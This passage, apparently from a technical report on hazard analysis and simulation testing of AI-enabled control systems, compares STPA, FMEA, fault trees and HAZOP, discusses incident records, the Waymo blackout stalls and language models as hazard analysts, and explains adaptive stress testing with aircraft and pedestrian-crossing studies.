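In learning systems, a bad command may also result from how the controller learned. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues argue in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) that the older methods suit systems whose behaviour is mostly deterministic and whose parts don't learn. They offer AI-specific prompts for the last step of STPA, covering the controller's decision rule, its internal picture of the process, the process itself, and the sensors and actuators. The prompts apply only to a simple control loop in operation, not to several AI agents acting at once.

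*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) goes further with DeepSTPA, which adds decisions made during development and individual functions of the machine-learning component to the map. DeepSTPA found hazards that plain STPA missed, but it was more complex and took longer. The paper acknowledges that finding more hazards was almost guaranteed, since a map with more control actions yields more unsafe ones.

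### How much the comparisons prove

Most published comparisons favour STPA, but the evidence behind them is weaker than the headline numbers suggest.

In a 2017 MIT thesis, *A system safety analysis of tomographic treatment*, Yamaguchi found 99 unsafe control actions in tomotherapy and compared them with the 74 failure modes that Broggi and colleagues had found. A failure mode is a way one step can go wrong, while an unsafe control action is a command combined with circumstances that make it dangerous. One failure mode may correspond to several unsafe control actions, or to none.

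The two analyses also cover different parts of the treatment. The 74 failure modes in the FMEA concern imaging and planning, while the STPA concentrated on delivering the radiation. A later FMEA of delivery found 30 more, and the combined total of 104 makes the FMEA list longer than the STPA list. In the journal version of the thesis, Yamaguchi and Thomas give 104 in one place and 74 in another. According to the thesis, all the causes in the FMEA were human factors, but Broggi and colleagues list a misaligned laser as one cause.

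The results for one error, treating the wrong patient, are more informative than the totals. The FMEA gave "lack of attention" as the cause, which a tester can do little with, whereas the STPA gave five explanations that each point to something to check. However, this may be the best-developed part of the STPA. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* notes that the earlier work focused on treating the wrong patient and did not make its full analysis available. Yamaguchi reported only ten causal scenarios for the 99 unsafe control actions, and half of them concern this error.

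In the largest of these radiotherapy analyses, *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) examined a system that draws up a new treatment plan from a scan taken during each session. They did not compare their method with another. They found 496 unsafe control actions for 119 control actions, set aside 257 that existing quality checks would catch, and prioritised the other 239. This is a sensible way to shorten the list, but it assumes that the existing checks work. For the grid controller, the same approach would set aside every bad command that the guard should block, including the battery command that it let through.

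A core team of seven met for an hour each month for a year, and each member did several hours of work between meetings. The work continued through the first year of treatments, so the list drew on experience as well as foresight. About 61% of the hazard labels the team assigned concerned delays and strain on the workflow, and 36% concerned wrongly delivered radiation, so the total of 496 would mislead a hospital worried about overdoses. Foote and colleagues could not measure whether their changes reduced errors, because they changed the workflow and the analysis at the same time.

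In *Using a systems-theoretic approach to analyze safety in radiation therapy* (Silvis-Cividjian, Verbakel and Admiraal, 2020), two radiotherapy experts and a software engineer applied STPA to intensity-modulated radiotherapy, which varies the strength of the beam to fit the shape of the tumour. They identified 142 potentially unsafe control actions and compared them with the results of an earlier analysis that used a healthcare version of FMEA. The paper reports that STPA caught the same hazards and some new ones. Comparing the contents of the two lists is a fairer test than comparing their lengths. But any second look at a mature process may find something new, and a second FMEA by a fresh team would have shown how much of the gain came from the method.

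Nuclear engineers have made similar comparisons. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American industry research body, tried six approaches to hazard analysis for digital controls and presented them to an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2014. According to the NRC's *Certification of the Minutes of the Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee* (2015), EPRI concluded that "no single method was sufficient" and that analysts had to combine several. The four main ones were event trees, STPA and two kinds of FMEA, one starting from functions and the other from components.

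The *STPA Primer*, from the method's developers, gives a more favourable account of EPRI's work. As Teikari relays it, only STPA found a scenario for an accident, unknown to the analysts, that had happened at a plant of that design. One such finding is encouraging but could be luck. At the Darlington plant in Canada, an engineer applied STPA to a shutdown system that had already gone through an FMEA. He found additional hazards, failure modes and causes, but none was particularly significant.

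The NRC's trial came closest to a blind test. *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) describes seminars and workshops for 59 staff members. In the workshops, groups of two to eight applied STPA to two real nuclear systems without knowing that flaws in each had led to real events. Every group found real flaws that the original design teams had missed or treated superficially. Groups of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

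But the organisers chose systems in which conventional analysis had already failed, so the trial can show that STPA catches some of what other methods miss, but not what it misses and they catch. No comparison groups used FMEA or fault trees on the same systems under the same conditions, so some of the success may come from having new people examine the systems with an expert on hand to answer questions. Thomas, who led the trial, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. The staff thought STPA a good complement to existing reviews, but they doubted whether the NRC could yet judge the quality of a company's analysis, since so much depends on the people who carry it out.

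*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) directly compared the three main methods on safety-critical software. Participants who used STPA were 12% more effective than those who used FMEA and 21% more effective than those who used fault trees, but they took an average of 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. The experiment found no significant difference in how easy the methods were to understand or use. It is better evidence than the radiotherapy totals because it measured the methods on the same scale. The gap it found is much smaller than a comparison such as 496 against 74 would suggest, and part of it may reflect the extra time.

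Differences between analysts make all these results harder to interpret. When Shebl and colleagues showed the hospital teams' work to other doctors, one consultant named important omissions, such as checking for allergies, and thought some failures deserved a much higher priority, while another had nothing to add. If two competent people can differ this much about one list, a comparison with one team per method cannot show whether the method or the team caused a difference in results. A convincing study would randomly assign several teams to each method and give them the same system and the same amount of time. Judges who don't know which method produced each list would then count the distinct serious scenarios. None of the comparisons above did all of this.

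### Combining the methods

Whichever method performs best, it makes sense to combine them, because each starts from something different and so misses different hazards. For the grid controller, FMEA identified the frozen meter, the fault tree showed that the dispatcher relied on the same meter, HAZOP added other ways a reading could be wrong, and STPA identified a command that becomes dangerous when the reading is wrong.

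The Korean reactor project used the methods in sequence. Engineers started from an FMEA of the whole system and picked out the hazards that software could contribute to. They then used HAZOP to find the weak areas in the software design, and fault trees to locate the exact error in each. This order limits the slowest work to the places that seem to need it, but any hazard the FMEA misses never reaches the later stages.

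HAZCADS (Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems) combines STPA and fault tree analysis in one model. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed it in research that EPRI sponsored. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) describes how analysts use the first three steps of STPA to find unsafe control actions and also build ordinary fault trees. They then insert the unsafe control actions into the trees as events and solve the trees for their cut sets, without assigning probabilities.

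Williams and Clark tried this on an invented system that supplies water to a reactor's steam generators. The ordinary fault tree gave 36 cut sets. The combined tree gave 256, made up of the same 36, 120 that mixed hardware failures with unsafe commands, and 100 that consisted of unsafe commands alone. Those 100 describe ways to lose the water supply with all the hardware intact, which an ordinary tree of component failures leaves out. Eight of the 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so if the model is complete, a plant could spend less effort protecting them, at least for this hazard.

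The increase from 36 to 256 calls for the same caution as the radiotherapy totals. In the grid controller's tree, event C stood for any useless action. If analysts replace it with the four unsafe versions of the battery command, the number of cut sets rises from five to eleven, but the danger to the grid doesn't change. The tester can now simulate four specific events instead of one vague one.

A team testing a system like the grid controller could reasonably begin with STPA, because its map of commands also defines the test boundary. The team can then apply FMEA to the meters, switches and battery, whose failure modes engineers know, and HAZOP questions to each data feed. A fault tree for each serious hazard shows which events several safeguards have in common. The team should record findings from every method in the same form as the battery scenario, with starting conditions, disturbances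 and a failure criterion, so that it can remove duplicates and hand the rest to testers.

The team will also have to revise the list once the system is in use, and review it again each time developers retrain an AI controller. *Re-evaluation of the prospective risk analysis* re-examined an analysis of an AI-driven radiotherapy system after one year of treatments. According to Foote and colleagues, some of the original concerns turned out not to apply, and several failures had occurred that the original FMEA did not anticipate. In a 2021 survey of German radiotherapy centres, only about half had ever updated their risk analysis.

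## Finding scenarios the analysts missed

A list of failure scenarios contains only what its analysts thought of. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are dangerous. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) explains that verification deals with the dangerous scenarios engineers already know, while validation has to look for the ones they don't. Analysts can start looking before any computer search by reading records of past incidents, identifying single events that disable several safeguards, and using a language model to suggest scenarios they may have overlooked.

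### Turning an incident into a test

An incident record proves that something can happen, even if it seemed unlikely beforehand. Suppose the log for the invented grid controller shows that a maintenance crew reconnected line D twenty minutes early, just as the controller was rearranging the same substation. Line C's loading reached 0.98 before the dispatcher reversed the controller's action. Nobody lost power, so this was a near miss.

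To turn the near miss into a test, the tester keeps the early reconnection and its timing, drops the names and date, and counts any loading above 1 as a failure, as usual. The tester then varies numbers such as demand and the dispatcher's reaction time. With demand 3% higher, line C might have exceeded its limit. The controller's logs are a good source of near misses, since any action that the guard blocks or the dispatcher reverses may be one.

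*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) automated these steps for self-driving cars. It used crash reports from the US road safety regulator, each of which contains fixed fields and a written description. It built templates from the fields, and each template combines the road type, the movements of the two vehicles, and whether the crash happened in a work zone.

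A language model then rewrote the description, keeping only the details that matter for a test. It turned the text into settings for a driving simulator, such as the map, the speeds and the starting gap between the vehicles. After a trial run, it adjusted the settings to bring the vehicles closer together. One round of adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the 16 scenarios that needed it.

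Parashar and Fan limited themselves to 20 scenarios, so they sorted the reports into 20 groups of similar crashes and made one scenario from each. This gave rare crashes more weight. Work zones appeared in only 9 of the 235 reports they used, but in three of the 20 groups. The simulated car had a collision on the first attempt in four scenarios: the three work-zone scenarios and one to which the language model had added a work zone by mistake. The driving program reacted less to traffic cones than to vehicles, and it often hit the cones. Twenty reports picked at random would have included fewer than one work zone on average, so testing with them might easily have missed this weakness.

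Only 17 of the 20 converted scenarios fully matched their templates. One report had no useful description, so the language model made up a plausible crash. It also rewrote crashes that the simulator could not reproduce. Testers should label such additions, because incident records are valuable as proof of what happened, which invented details do not provide. The program under test was also simpler than, and different from, the software involved in the original crashes, so the results show that the conversion can work but provide little evidence about commercial cars.

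### Reporting bias

Parashar and Fan started with 2,295 crash reports. They dropped 384 because the descriptions were blacked out, then dropped every crash with a movement that the simulator could not easily reproduce, such as reversing. That left 235, about one in ten. Of the 25 possible templates, 11 did not appear. Crashes that fit those templates may be rare, or the filtering may have removed them.

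The remaining counts are also hard to interpret. Work zones account for 4% of the crashes, but judging whether they are dangerous requires knowing how much of the driving took place there.

Reporting bias begins earlier, when people decide what to write down. Suppose 20 meters on the example grid freeze and set off an alarm, and another 20 freeze silently. If staff record 80% of the faults with an alarm and 5% of those without, the log will contain 16 faults with an alarm and one without. An analyst who trusted the log would think silent faults were sixteen times rarer, although they are equally common and harder to catch.

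Companies may also have reasons to withhold information. Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a company representative declined to tell state regulators how many had stalled, citing trade secrets. Waymo released a figure three weeks later. Testers should therefore use incident records mainly to learn what can happen, and other sources to estimate how often it does.

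### One event that hits several safeguards

Analysts would have struggled to find the San Francisco power cut scenario in older records, because Waymo's cars had coped with smaller power cuts. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city on 20 December. Traffic lights went dark across the affected area.

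Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the cut. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits until someone answers. The power cut caused what Waymo calls a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The resulting backlog delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

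Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission a timeline. The first signals went dark around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Requests rose well above usual at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of late confirmations.

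A service can cope for hours and then fail quickly when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose remote workers can answer 20 requests a minute from cars that need help. They keep up easily when 10 requests arrive each minute, but when 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 55 minutes, 275 cars are waiting, and the newest request will take nearly 14 minutes to reach the front. Cars that wait at junctions also slow the traffic around them, which can cause more stops.

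The same event weakened other things that the safeguard relied on. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's filing attributes the slow confirmations to the volume of requests, and it is unclear how much the network outage contributed. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's telephone line for emergency services that needed a car moved. City dispatchers called it 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One incident delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and in another a car blocked firefighters on their way to the substation fire.

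Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The evidence supports him. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and a larger fleet sends more requests in the same power cut. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, which is enough only if few cars need help at the same time.

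A single car tested at one dark junction would probably have passed. To find this failure, testers would have had to simulate hundreds of cars sharing a fixed number of remote workers. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, and a company that treats each car as independent may have difficulty clearing them.

Analysts can look for common causes by writing down what each safeguard needs in order to work, including power, communications, data, software and staff. Any need that appears twice is a possible common cause. A fault tree can show that one event disables two safeguards, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the event also gives the remaining safeguards more work. For the grid controller, the answers could look like this:

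| Event | What it disables | What it makes busier |
|---|---|---|
| Storm | Two lines and the meter readings from the area | The dispatcher, who takes over while repair crews are calling |
| Faulty software update | Every controller and guard with the new version | Dispatchers in every region at once |
| Wrong time signal | The check for old readings | The alarm system, because good readings look out of date |
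| Power cut at the control centre | The dispatcher's screens and telephones | The controller, which has to work unsupervised |

Each row gives testers a scenario in which several disturbances start together. Testers should also list the ways a fix could fail or create new risks. For example, Waymo can now notify its cars that a region has lost power, so they no longer have to request confirmation at dark traffic lights. This should prevent the backlog of requests, but it removes a human check when the streets are most disorderly. If the notice travels over a cellular network, the power cut may also stop it from arriving.

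### Language models as additional analysts

A language model can draft a list of hazards in minutes. The list's value depends on how many items are wrong and how many serious hazards are missing. Most published results cover incorrect items rather than omissions, because researchers usually ask experts to grade what the model produced.

In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft braking system, along with lists of losses and hazards. The model wrote 50 unsafe control actions and 50 scenarios that could lead to a loss. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions as correct and useful, six as correct but useless, and five as incorrect. They rated 49 of the 50 loss scenarios as correct and useful.

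The second result is much weaker than it looks. The lists given to the model included hazards from other systems, and 22 of the loss scenarios were about those hazards. One describes a satellite that fails to collect scientific data. The raters accepted all 22 because STPA allows a scenario to be linked directly to a hazard, but a person testing aircraft brakes can't use them. That leaves 27 useful scenarios out of 50. The brake system also comes from a public handbook that may have been in the model's training data.

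The same study gives a better reason to use a model as a second reader. When asked which hazards could lead to which losses, the model proposed links that were not in the handbook. At least one of these was a real omission, the link between needlessly exposing a non-patient to radiation and physical injury.

Other results are mixed. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, cites one study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions ChatGPT wrote, and another in which only 19–37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four models made sense. These studies used older models, so current error rates are probably lower. Omissions may be harder to fix. Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering and found recurring problems, including missed rare hazards and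 generic or duplicate entries. A team most needs an additional analyst to find rare hazards. Gangopadhyay and colleagues want future studies to measure omissions directly by comparing models with expert analyses of non-public systems.

False suggestions matter less if testers can check them easily. If rejecting a suggestion takes one simulation run, finding a new hazard is worth testing five bad suggestions in 50. Hodge and colleagues build on this idea with a system in which one language model proposes unusual scenarios, another criticises them, and a simulator runs the revised versions. The results then guide the next proposals. The simulator can check suggestions only for hazards it can represent.

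### What a model's list does to the people who read it

Siddique's main concern is that engineers who start from a model's list will find fewer of the hazards the list omits. He describes four ways this could happen. The list may limit what engineers think of as a hazard. Checking its items may take up the time they need to think independently. They may doubt a hazard that isn't on the list, and managers may shorten the schedule because the model works fast.

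He puts this into a formula. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of all hazards and the model finds 65%. After reading the model's list, the engineer keeps 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of their usual ability to find other hazards, where each factor represents one effect. They then find only about 9% of the hazards the model missed, so the two together find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or about 68%, which is worse than the engineer alone.

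Siddique chose all these values for illustration and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Based on the formula, an experiment should measure the share of hazards missed by the model that the engineer still finds. With Siddique's values, the combination does better than the engineer alone only if that share is more than 57%.

Siddique also calculates results for other ways of working. Engineers and a model that work separately and then combine their lists would find 88% of hazards. An engineer who finishes a list before asking the model for gaps would find 90%, and one who uses the model only for tasks such as formatting would find 84%. The 88% isn't directly comparable with the 68% for letting the model go first, because it assumes three engineers rather than one. With three reviewers, his formula gives about 73% when the model goes first. The difference between 88% and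 90% means little, because only the 88% allows for hazards that everyone misses.

The closest measured result that Siddique cites is from a field experiment with 758 management consultants, in which those who used AI on tasks beyond its abilities performed 19 percentage points worse. AI assistance can therefore harm skilled work, although the participants were not safety engineers looking for hazards. Even so, it makes sense for a team to finish its own list of scenarios before consulting the model. The model should then receive the control structure without that list, so that its suggestions don't just follow the team's thinking.

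### Estimating how many scenarios are missing

Separate lists have another use, which is to estimate how much both of them missed. Suppose team A finds 40 scenarios for the grid controller and team B finds 30, with 20 in common. Team B found 20 of team A's 40, so it seems to find about half of what exists. If its 30 scenarios are half of the total, the total is 60:

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 different scenarios, so about 10 remain unseen. This method is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to estimate animal populations. The estimate is rough because the lists are short. If the teams had 17 scenarios in common instead of 20, the estimated total would be about 71, with 18 unseen.

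Someone also has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same scenario. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) compared hazard analyses by different language models. Matching them by shared words gave an overlap 43–61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning. If the grid teams recognised only 10 of their 20 matches, they would estimate 120 scenarios in total instead of 60.

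Shared blind spots cause the opposite error. The calculation assumes that team B is as likely to find a scenario that team A missed as one that team A found. Suppose there are 100 scenarios, 40 of which involve the communications network, and neither team includes anyone who understands it. The teams could find 40 and 30 of the other 60, with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 60, which implies that 10 scenarios remain unseen, but the actual number would be 50.

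If some scenarios are obvious and others are obscure, both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, and the large overlap will make their lists look more complete than they are. This can happen even when the teams are capable of finding every scenario. A language model may not solve the problem, since it may have been trained on the same textbooks and published analyses that the engineers studied.

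The estimate also becomes too low if one team sees the other's list. Suppose team B reads team A's list and adopts 10 more of its scenarios. Team B now has 40 scenarios, 30 of them shared, so the estimated total is 40 × 40 / 30, or about 53. The estimated number of missed scenarios falls from 10 to about three, although neither team has found a new one.

For teams with similar backgrounds, the estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum. An estimate of 10 unseen scenarios is a good reason to keep looking, but the team may still have missed some even if the estimate is zero. The estimate also doesn't measure severity, and one missing scenario could be a regional blackout. A sensible stopping rule for the grid team would be to keep bringing in reviewers with different expertise, such as a communications engineer and a field technician, until two in a row add no scenario that could cut off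 customers.

Incident records provide a further check, because they don't depend on what the analysts can imagine. Shebl and colleagues checked the hospital teams' lists against incident reports, and the grid teams can do the same with records they set aside before they start. If their 50 scenarios covered 12 of 20 incidents, or 60%, the estimated total would be about 83 scenarios (50 divided by 0.6) rather than 60. Even that could be too low, because people tend to report the incidents that are easiest to notice.

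## Searching for failures in simulation

The frozen-meter scenario for the invented grid controller doesn't specify when the meter freezes or how much charge is left in the battery. Only some combinations of the two cause an overload. A computer can run thousands of combinations overnight, and it can also vary things that no analyst would list, such as a small error in every reading at every step. The number of failures it finds depends on how it chooses the runs.

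### Why random trials waste effort

The simplest approach is to draw disturbances at random, at their real-world rates, and wait for a failure. Suppose the grid controller fails on one simulated day in 50,000. Testers would need to simulate about 150,000 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At ten seconds per simulated day, this takes more than 17 days of computing, nearly all of it spent simulating days when nothing goes wrong. A day on which line B reaches a loading of 0.99 is a useful hint, but the next day's disturbances are drawn without using it.

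Making every disturbance more frequent is of limited help in finding realistic failures. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) tested this approach on a simulated car turning left across traffic. Drawing all disturbances with equal probability caused more collisions than drawing them at their assumed rates, but the collisions involved so many rare disturbances that they were extremely unlikely to happen on a road.

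### Optimisation, path planning and reinforcement learning

Falsification, the search for any disturbance that causes a failure, can use several kinds of algorithm, and each suits a different problem.

An optimiser treats the whole run as a list of numbers and adjusts them to reduce the safety margin. If the margin is 0.05 when the meter freezes at 6 p.m. and 0.02 when it freezes at 6.30 p.m., the optimiser might try 7 p.m. next. It needs only a score at the end of each run, so it suits scenarios with a few numbers to adjust. It works less well for long sequences. For example, a separate error for each of 59 meters at each of 288 steps makes 16,992 numbers. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) points out that general optimisers do not use the order in which such numbers take effect.

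Path planning comes from robotics, and a common version grows a tree of situations the simulation has already reached. The algorithm picks a random target situation, finds the nearest one in the tree, returns the simulation to it and applies a disturbance that moves it closer to the target. This works well for vehicles, where "nearest" can mean a distance in metres. For a power grid, it is hard to say whether a 10% difference in battery charge is larger or smaller than one switch in a different position. The tester must also be able to read and restore the simulator's full state, which many simulators don't allow.

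Reinforcement learning produces a rule for choosing the next disturbance based on the current situation. It suits long runs in which the most harmful disturbance depends on what the system has just done. For example, cutting a line can do the most harm shortly after the controller has emptied the battery. This method requires many simulations.

All these methods can get stuck in one part of the search space. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues that the most difficult tasks may not be the ones that expose failures. It recommends spreading the tests evenly if testers have no idea where failures lie. Its own method prioritizes the regions that look most prone to failure but keeps the tests spread out.

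### Adaptive stress testing

Most failures that a search can find are uninteresting. As Lee and colleagues note, another car can always swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, and no driving program could avoid that collision. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely failure.

At each step t, the simulation is in a state s_t, and an adversary chooses a disturbance x_t, which has probability density p(x_t | s_t). Of all the disturbance sequences that end in a failure, the search looks for the one with the largest product of these densities, p(x_0 | s_0) × p(x_1 | s_1) × ….

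Reinforcement learning adds up rewards and doesn't multiply them, so the method uses logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Lee and colleagues give the adversary these rewards:

- log p(x | s) for each disturbance, which is lower for less likely disturbances
- a fixed bonus, which can be zero, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d measures how far the run was from failing

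The last term guides the search before it has found any failure, because the penalty is smaller for a near miss than for a run that stays far from failure. After the first failure, the search favors more likely failures but not more severe ones, because a brief overload and a regional blackout receive the same bonus. Testers who care about the blackout have to define it as a separate failure and run the search again.

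### A worked example

Suppose the meter on line B makes an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero at each of four steps. The log density of an error of x standard deviations is −x²/2 plus a constant. The constant is the same for every sequence, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Errors at the four steps | Sum of −x²/2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | −8 | Failure |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −4.5 | Failure |
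| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | No failure |

The scores of the two failures differ by 3.5, so the second has e^3.5, or about 33, times the probability density of the first. Errors can take any value, so every exact sequence has probability zero, and the ratio instead compares the chances of landing within the same very small distance of each sequence. Either failure would be enough for falsification. An engineer who saw only the first might add a filter that removes sudden jumps, which would let the more likely failure through.

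The third row shows why the penalty has to be large. If the run without errors ends with a margin of 0.30 and the testers use that margin as d, its total score is −0.30, which is higher than −4.5, so the adversary would learn to leave the meter alone. Multiplying the margin by 1,000 raises the penalty to 300, which puts the run's score well below −4.5.

The example also assumes that the errors are independent. A meter with a calibration fault tends to read too low for hours at a time, so four similar errors in a row are much more likely than this model implies. Testers can represent such a fault by including the meter's condition in the state.

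### What access the search needs

Adaptive stress testing treats the system as a black box, so it needs access only to the simulator. The simulator must be able to start a run and advance it by one step. It must also report how likely the last disturbance was, whether a failure has occurred and how close the run came to one.

Lee and colleagues found a way to search simulators with a hidden state. Simulators produce random events from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same events. The adversary chooses a seed at each step, so the search can return to an earlier situation by replaying the seeds that led to it. Engineers can reproduce every failure exactly in the same way.

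Replay does not work for systems that vary between identical runs, like the clinical agents described earlier, unless testers also control the system's randomness or replay its recorded answers.

### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. The US aviation regulator supplied the prototypes as compiled programs. The researchers defined failure by the 500-foot and 100-foot separation rule described earlier. The simulated pilots always obeyed instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones. The adversary controlled how they flew when they were not following an instruction.

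The search method was Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences and explores promising branches more often. At each branching point, it compares the options by

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where Q is the average total reward after choosing that option, n is how often the search has chosen it, N is how often the search has visited the branching point, and c sets the weight on exploration. Options with few trials get a larger bonus, which keeps the search from settling too early.

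The search ran 2,000 rounds on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found a near-collision in 18 of them. In a separate laptop comparison with equal computing time for both methods, tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random trials found none at any time limit tried.

The starting positions were likely to lead to a conflict and the adversary was trying to cause one, so the 18% is not an accident rate. Most of the failures also required unusual flying, such as a pilot climbing steeply towards another aircraft just before passing it. Lee and colleagues believe such manoeuvres are even rarer than they assumed in their model, because real pilots get an early traffic alert that was missing from the simulator.

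The search with three aircraft was more useful. It found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters, and in some of them all three aircraft received the same climb rate and so gained no vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and in rare cases each one gets conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it, but the search found it without any hint, which is good evidence for the method.

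Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting positions, they found failures unique to ACAS X in 10 and to TCAS in 22. ACAS X had also done better in random simulations in other studies, though these counts don't measure how much safer it is. The same technique would suit a grid controller after retraining, because it searches directly for situations that the old version handled and the new one doesn't.

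### The pedestrian-crossing study

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the car's sensor errors. The driving program was deliberately unsafe, as it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. The new method was deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances. The baseline was the tree search from the aircraft study rather than random trials.

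| Scenario | Simulation steps, tree search (as reported) | Tree search, average per run | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the road | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian farther back | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million |

The paper claims that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. The reported figures support this for the first and third scenarios, but in the second it needed 43%. The tree search figures are also the average for one run multiplied by 100, to represent the effort needed for a reliable result. Without that multiplication, deep reinforcement learning needed about 16% and 6% of the steps in the first and third scenarios, and 43 times as many in the second. The neural network also received the pedestrians' positions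 and speeds, which tree search did not. Deep reinforcement learning does seem to work better for hard searches, but its advantage is smaller than the paper claims and disappears when a collision is easy to find.

Deep reinforcement learning also found more probable collisions than tree search in all three scenarios. Tree search chooses seeds rather than the disturbances themselves, so small, unnecessary sensor errors remained throughout each run. These errors lowered its scores, but its collisions were less probable even with them removed.

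The pedestrian was to blame in the first and third scenarios. Only the second suggested a fix, which was to make the car look for people beyond the kerb.

Neither study provides much evidence about the safety of current AI systems, but researchers still use the method. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to control systems at sea.

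### Unavoidable failures

A search that rewards every collision will often find collisions that the car could not have prevented. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) tried to exclude these with a set of formal driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The rules define a minimum safe distance based on both parties' speeds and braking ability, and specify how each party must respond once the distance becomes too small. Their modified search counted a collision only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set share of the run.

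Corso, Du and colleagues then drew 1,000 sequences from each version of the search and kept those that ended in a collision. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. With the new reward, it behaved improperly at some point in every collision sequence, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one case, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian in front of it.

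The result depends on the values used in the rules. Corso, Du and colleagues set the reaction time to zero because their simulated car had no delay, and a longer reaction time would have excused more collisions.

Power grids have no equivalent rulebook, but testers can use the replay check described earlier, as long as the replay starts early enough. By the time line B is overloaded, the controller may have no good options left because it mistakenly emptied the battery an hour before. Unavoidable failures still leave people without power, so they belong in a separate list for the grid's planners, who can add a line or a larger battery.

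### Repeated failures

After a search finds one failure, the easiest way for it to get more reward is to repeat that failure with small variations. Corso, Du and colleagues showed this with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing. They asked for 25 failures, and in all 25 the first car had stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

Their remedy was to add a reward for failures that differ from earlier ones. They divided each path into the same number of segments and took the average distance between matching segments as the measure of difference. With the same number of search rounds, they got these results:

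| Type of failure | Original reward | With reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car comes too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures exposed two weaknesses that the original search had missed. A pedestrian was still at fault in most of the results, because the study did not combine this remedy with the driving rules.

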